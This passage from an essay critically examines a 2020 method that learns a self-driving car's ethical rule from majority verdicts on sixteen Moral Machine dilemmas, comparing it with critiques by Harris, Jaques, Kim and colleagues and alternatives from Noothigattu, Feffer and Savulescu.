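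The real verdicts avoid this problem because they need only one clause. Find-S gives (−1 −4 −1 3 −4 −1), which means that an action is preferable if it does at least three points better on legality and at most one point worse on each of persons, adults and young people. The clause covers all sixteen positive cases and no negative ones. It allows the car to sacrifice one more person for the sake of legality, so it fits the authors' interpretation quite well, and better than the incorrect result they printed.

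The table compares three rules that all reproduce the sixteen majority verdicts. The third is the simplest rule that treats legality as decisive. The verdicts do not establish what the public wants in other cases.

| New dilemma | The two published clauses | Find-S on the real verdicts | Δlegal ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one law-abiding man or one male jaywalker | tie | tie | spare the law-abiding man |
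| one law-abiding man or one jaywalking boy | spare the boy | tie | spare the man |
| one law-abiding man or five male jaywalkers | spare the law-abiding man | tie | spare the law-abiding man |

The first row is the simplest test of "spare the legal over the illegal", and two of the rules fail it. The published clauses fail because they apply in both directions, as the clauses learned from the invented policy did. The Find-S clause fails because it requires a differential of 3 and one person against one gives only 2, so it applies in neither direction.

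Mitchell points out that Find-S cannot show whether its answer is the only one that fits the examples. The same chapter describes another algorithm, Candidate-Elimination, which produces a compact description of every rule that fits. This would be more useful for public policy than a single clause, since officials could see which decisions the votes had settled and which remained open. But like Find-S, it works poorly when the examples contain errors, and examples based on narrow survey majorities are likely to contain some.

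### From pedestrians to drivers

The German guidelines left open when a car may put its driver's safety ahead of other people's. Awad and colleagues end by suggesting that the policy of sparing the legal may help in some of these cases, by supporting the driver when the people outside the car are acting illegally.

None of the sixteen dilemmas has anyone inside the car, and none of the six duties concerns passengers. To apply the rule to a dilemma with a driver, we first have to decide how the driver scores on legality. We can't take that score from the Moral Machine, because Awad and colleagues deliberately gave passengers no legal status, reasoning that passengers don't decide to cross a road.

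Suppose the driver scores 0 on legality and everyone is an adult man. With one jaywalker, sparing the driver gives a differential of 1 and sparing the jaywalker gives −1. Both meet the published minimum of −2, so the two actions tie, as they do with two jaywalkers. With three, the differentials are 3 and −3, and only sparing the driver meets the minimum. The car may therefore sacrifice the driver to save one or two jaywalkers, but must save him if three would die. Counting the driver as law-abiding merely lowers that threshold from three jaywalkers to two. A minimum of 1 would remove this absurdity and support sparing the driver every time, but it has no more support in the votes than −2 does.

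The 2018 averages show a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and a stronger one for law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers. They don't establish that people would spare a passenger over a jaywalker, because Awad and colleagues measured the first preference only at crossings without signals and the second only between pedestrians. The averages would also have been a poor guide to how people weigh the number of lives against legality.

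The suggestion may still be right, and the Moral Machine could have tested it. The site showed dilemmas in which a car had to choose between passengers and jaywalkers. In an example that Awad and colleagues print, a car can either hit three adults and a dog crossing on a red light or swerve into a barrier and kill its only passenger. A set of such dilemmas, with a duty for passengers added to the list, would have put the question to the public directly.

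## Who should decide, experts or the public

A better survey would still leave open why the public's answers should count at all. Awad and colleagues argue for counting them as follows:

1. Experts sometimes cannot agree on a question of life and death, because even from an ethical perspective it is not always clear which view is correct.
2. In such cases every side of the trade-off is defensible, though none is ideal.
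3. Consulting the public produces a decision, promotes democratic values, makes people readier to accept the technology and gives them a sense of involvement.
4. Policy experts may therefore use citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker.

Awad, Anderson, Anderson and Liao acknowledge that the public can be biased, ill-informed or swayed by irrelevant factors, and in a footnote they limit the majority's say to "a tiny number of possible circumstances". Their optimism comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought the public could contribute usefully to democratic decisions if communication about the issues was clear and accessible.

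The argument is modest because the public only chooses among answers that experts already consider defensible. But the method has no step in which experts judge which answers are defensible. In the trial, nobody first asked a panel of experts whether a car may kill two jaywalkers to save one law-abiding person, or showed that experts could not agree on the question.

The claim about acceptance also needs evidence, which the paper does not supply. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier survey by the Moral Machine group in which 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But when the same participants rated their willingness to buy on a scale up to 100, they gave 50 to a car that protected them and their families and only 19 to one that would sacrifice them. A policy that most people support can therefore still discourage them from buying the cars.

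The tie-breaker was a change of direction for the Andersons, who had wanted machines to stay out of genuine disputes among ethicists. In 2014, they offered GenEth as a way to find out whether ethicists in such a dispute disagreed about which features are relevant, how far each action involves them, or how much weight they deserve. The ethicists could then discuss and perhaps resolve that disagreement. The 2020 paper does not explain the change, and one passage still describes learning from cases in which "a consensus exists" about the preferable action.

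A vote can replace only part of that discussion. It can show how much weight, if any, people give to a feature in the vignettes, but it cannot correct the scores the researchers gave each action.

### From opinion to justification

The philosopher John Harris attacked the Moral Machine in *The Immoral Machine* (2019). He reconstructs the reasoning behind it in four steps. First, researchers find out what the public prefers. Second, they claim popular acceptance and tell buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they presume that the public's agreement gives them a moral license. Fourth, they take this license to permit them to program cars to spare or condemn people outside the vehicle. Harris thinks the project fails at every step.

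Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Their example of the mistake is "Few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical." A survey result is a fact about people, so it cannot show by itself what a car ought to do. The argument would need another premise, such as that machines ought to reflect the values people actually have. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because whole societies have condoned slavery.

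They apply the objection to both projects that the 2020 paper combines. They accept the Moral Machine as a summary of cultural preferences but object to treating that summary as ethics. Against the Andersons, they argue that we cannot tell whether ethicists' intuitions match valid principles until we have identified those principles in some other way, and then we could use the principles directly. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, a later version, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) add that irrelevant factors sway the intuitions of professional ethicists as much as those of lay people.

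Neither Harris nor Kim and colleagues were discussing the tie-breaker argument, and part of their criticism does not apply to it. The argument includes the normative premise that public preference may decide between defensible answers when experts cannot. Slavery is not a counterexample, because it is not a defensible answer. The moral license that Harris finds missing would come from the experts' judgment that either answer is permissible. But all of this depends on experts making that judgment, a step the method lacks.

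The evidence about ethicists' biases also weakens the case for leaving everything to them. Savulescu and colleagues point out that moral theories rest partly on philosophers' intuitions, so ignoring the public risks "the tyranny of the unusual few". They hold that an intuition can lend some support to a moral view unless it turns out to come from prejudice or bias, and that it lends more support if people in many cultures share it.

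Awad and the cognitive scientist Sydney Levine respond to worries of this kind in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist. They do not want anyone to turn Moral Machine preferences directly into policy or give those preferences to engineers to code into cars. In their view, experts may overrule the public but should know what it thinks, if only because they will have to explain their decisions. This is a good defense of the Moral Machine as a survey, but it fits the 2020 paper less well because one of the two things that paper's method produces is a rule for machines to follow.

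### Judging a case and judging a policy

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that the website poses the wrong question, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Visitors decide what one car should do once, whereas a programmer sets a rule for every car and so has to ask what sort of world that rule would create.

Many people would swerve to save a baby and hit an elderly person instead. If every car did this, Jaques argues, old people could no longer safely cross a supermarket parking lot where children were running about. Similarly, if cars always swerved onto the sidewalk to avoid people in the road, everyone would be safer walking in the road than on the sidewalk.

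She is criticizing the Moral Machine, but one of her examples is almost identical to the policy that the 2020 paper draws from it. She argues that a rule of sparing pedestrians who cross legally over jaywalkers amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking. People do not deserve to die for small wrongs, she says, and in a place like Manhattan they may hardly be able to cross the street without jaywalking.

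Some of these predictions depend on how often cars face such choices. The parking lot is dangerous for old people only if unavoidable collisions are common there, and Awad and colleagues expect them to be very rare. The point about jaywalking still applies however rare crashes are, because the rule would always put the same people's lives second.

The 2020 method could partly meet the objection, since it produces a written policy that people can judge as a whole. Someone who saved the law-abiding pedestrian in all sixteen dilemmas might still reject "spare the legal over the illegal" as a rule for every street in the country. But Awad and colleagues do not include a second round in which the public considers the rule itself. In the Behavioral Scientist article, Awad and Levine accept that simple dilemmas should not distract from how self-driving cars distribute risk on the road.

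Jaques would first try to prevent the dilemmas, with guardrails, better crosswalks and clear sightlines, and might leave those that remain to chance. None of the sixteen dilemmas included chance as an answer, which may matter when the two sides are close. Savulescu and colleagues describe a study in which 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives over one, and the other two preferred to toss a coin. When choosing between two infants whose life expectancies differed only slightly, such as 40 and 41 years, participants tended to prefer the coin.

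### Majorities and minorities

Awad and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of the majority", which Feffer, Heidari and Lipton study mathematically in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). They examine a system that represents each person's preferences as a list of weights, one for each feature of a dilemma, and averages the lists. Their model divides people into two groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. The angle between the two groups' lists, treated as arrows, measures how much the groups disagree.

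Even if everyone reports honestly, the smaller group wins less than its share of the disputed cases. A group that makes up 30% of the population wins about 26% of them when the angle is 90 degrees, and only about 13% when it is 150 degrees. If people can misreport their weights, the larger group can exaggerate until the average matches what it really wants. Whenever the model has a stable outcome, in which neither group could gain by changing its report, the larger group wins every disputed case.

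The 2020 paper does not average weights, so these figures do not apply to it. But with two such groups, a majority vote on each vignette is harsher on the smaller group than averaging is, because the larger group wins every disagreement even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues find the same result when the median of each weight is used instead of the average.

Real populations don't divide so neatly, and a person in the minority on one vignette may be in the majority on the next. But that was little help in the sixteen dilemmas. Anyone who always saved the larger group would have been on the losing side in eight of them, whether 5% or 49% of respondents agreed.

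Losing a vote is also different from being put at risk by the rule. A majority might vote to sacrifice members of an unpopular group, and Awad and colleagues rely on expert oversight to guard against this. Experts can protect such a group by keeping the feature that identifies it out of the vignettes. For people who are merely outvoted, the authors suggest using another voting rule that gives a fair or representative result where majority voting has limitations, but they do not name one.

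Feffer and colleagues consider choosing one person at random and adopting that person's preferences. This gives each group a chance of winning in proportion to its size and removes any reason to lie about preferences. But it ignores everyone else's preferences, which is hard to defend when lives are at stake. They conclude that a better voting rule is not enough and that people with conflicting values need ways to debate those values.

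### Who chooses the features

Expert oversight again raises the question of who controls the vignettes. Awad and colleagues concede that the choice of features is debatable, often biased, and can strongly affect the outcome. Kim and colleagues had already raised this problem for the Moral Machine. If designers leave race out of the dilemmas to avoid recording racism, they have made an ethical choice. The results no longer accurately reflect the culture, and nobody has tested the remaining preferences against ethical principles.

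The objection is sound, but leaving race out is still better than letting people vote on it. The objection shows that experts need to give their reasons for each factor they include or exclude. Many doubt that cars can detect age and gender reliably. One reason Awad and colleagues give for including them anyway is that, after a crash, the public will see who died and react accordingly. This is a reason to find out what people think about age and gender, but it does not show that a car should have duties concerning them.

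The authors suggest that future design processes combine citizen involvement with screening by experts. They leave the details open, including what happens when citizens want a feature that experts reject. If experts have the last word, citizens can propose features but cannot stop experts from rejecting a feature.

Two years later, *Computational ethics*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, described a procedure for allocating donated kidneys that fills in part of the design. Researchers first ask the public which features of a patient are morally relevant, such as urgency, and which are not, such as race. They then ask people to choose between pairs of patients, and train a system on the weights that these choices reveal. Finally, they adjust the weights in light of experiments on what unbiased participants would choose. Both Andersons contributed to the article, as did Kim, the critic of their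 earlier work.

### Aggregating first or learning first

The 2020 method takes a vote on each vignette and then learns one rule from the results. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, do this in the opposite order. Awad worked on both projects. The earlier system, which is the one that Feffer and colleagues criticize, works in four steps:

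1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes.
2. The system learns a model of each voter, with a weight for every feature.
3. It averages the weights of all the voters.
4. In a new dilemma, it chooses the outcome with the highest weighted score.

Noothigattu and colleagues applied this to about 18 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million voters, using 23 features. To test the averaging, they compared its choices with the results of a vote based on the individual models' rankings. The results matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

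These figures show that averaging loses little information, but they don't show that the models represent the voters well. The average voter had made only about 14 comparisons, whereas in a simulation with ten features, the system needed 30 comparisons per voter to pick the right winner 84% of the time.

Awad and colleagues say that their approach differs in learning after aggregation, giving experts a definite role, and producing a rule that people can interpret. They do not discuss a problem with learning after aggregation, which is that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Suppose three actions score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on three duties, and each of three voters cares only about a different duty. By two votes to one, the first action beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

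The learning program would accept these verdicts, because three clauses, each with one of the winning differentials as its minimums, cover all three positive cases and none of the negative ones. But every action then has a strictly preferable alternative, so under the paper's definition the machine has no acceptable action. Averaging the voters' weights instead gives all three actions the same score, so the machine may take any of them. The sixteen real verdicts contain no such cycle, but verdicts on a larger set of vignettes could.

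### Screening what the public prefers

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, which gives public opinion less power than either system. It adapts John Rawls's idea that we should adjust our judgments about particular cases and our general principles until they fit together.

In the first stage, researchers check that the sample is representative, that the answers do not depend on the wording or order of the questions, and that people had time to think. Where possible, they also compare people's answers with their behavior. In the second stage, policymakers and other deliberators test the remaining preferences against several ethical theories. A preference gains support with each theory it fits, and they discard it if it conflicts with all or most reasonable theories, however popular it is.

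A preference based on sex shows how the methods differ. Suppose a car must kill either a man or a woman, everything else is equal, and 60% of people would save the woman. In the last column, the other 40% feel twice as strongly about saving the man, so their weight in the voting-based system is −2, compared with +1 for the majority.

| Method | Everyone feels equally strongly | The minority feels twice as strongly |
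|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, if experts include sex | save the woman | save the woman |
| Awad and colleagues, if experts exclude sex | no preference | no preference |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | save the woman | save the man |
| Savulescu and colleagues | no preference | no preference |

Noothigattu and colleagues would consult the voters only if technical and legal constraints had not settled the matter. A legal ban on distinctions by sex could therefore block their result, but nothing in the voting itself would.

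Savulescu and colleagues reject the preference for saving one sex over the other because none of the three theories they consider supports it. Kantians hold that human dignity requires equal treatment. Contractualists argue that if we did not know whether we would be the man or the woman, we would want an equal chance of being saved. Utilitarians care about well-being, which has no robust link to sex.

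The experts in the 2020 method could reach the same result by leaving sex out, but the paper includes no test for deciding whether to do so. Savulescu and colleagues also want people to audit what the finished algorithm does. Such an audit could have caught the unnecessary conditions on sex that the program added to its rule.

The procedure Savulescu and colleagues propose is less decisive about the policy the trial actually produced. A preference for the law-abiding depends on whether people who create a risk should bear more of it. Savulescu and colleagues expect theories to disagree about this, since contractualists can appeal to what people deserve while utilitarians consider only consequences. They admit they have no ready method for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject. Experts also choose which theories to consult, so they have as much influence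 here as when they choose features.

In *Computational ethics*, Awad and colleagues similarly propose comparing formal principles with the judgments of representative samples of experts and the public, and revising the principles or the judgments when they conflict. The 2020 method works in only one direction, deriving a principle from verdicts. If its rule meant killing a law-abiding man to save a jaywalking boy, researchers using the newer approach would treat this as a test case and consider whether to change the rule.

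Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026), in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare Savulescu's procedure with referendums, using the example of whether health services should take patients' responsibility for their own illness into account. They argue that referendums give everyone a vote but produce coarse results that don't show people's reasons or the conditions they would attach. Savulescu's procedure uses surveys, focus groups and citizen juries to find these out, and they conclude that it can give a policy stronger legitimacy.

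A vote on sixteen dilemmas is more detailed than a referendum because it shows how verdicts change with the circumstances, but neither records people's reasons. Some respondents may have saved the law-abiding pedestrian because they blamed the jaywalkers, and others because they wanted people to be able to rely on traffic signals. The two groups would vote alike in all sixteen dilemmas, but they might disagree about a child who ran into the road without understanding the signal.
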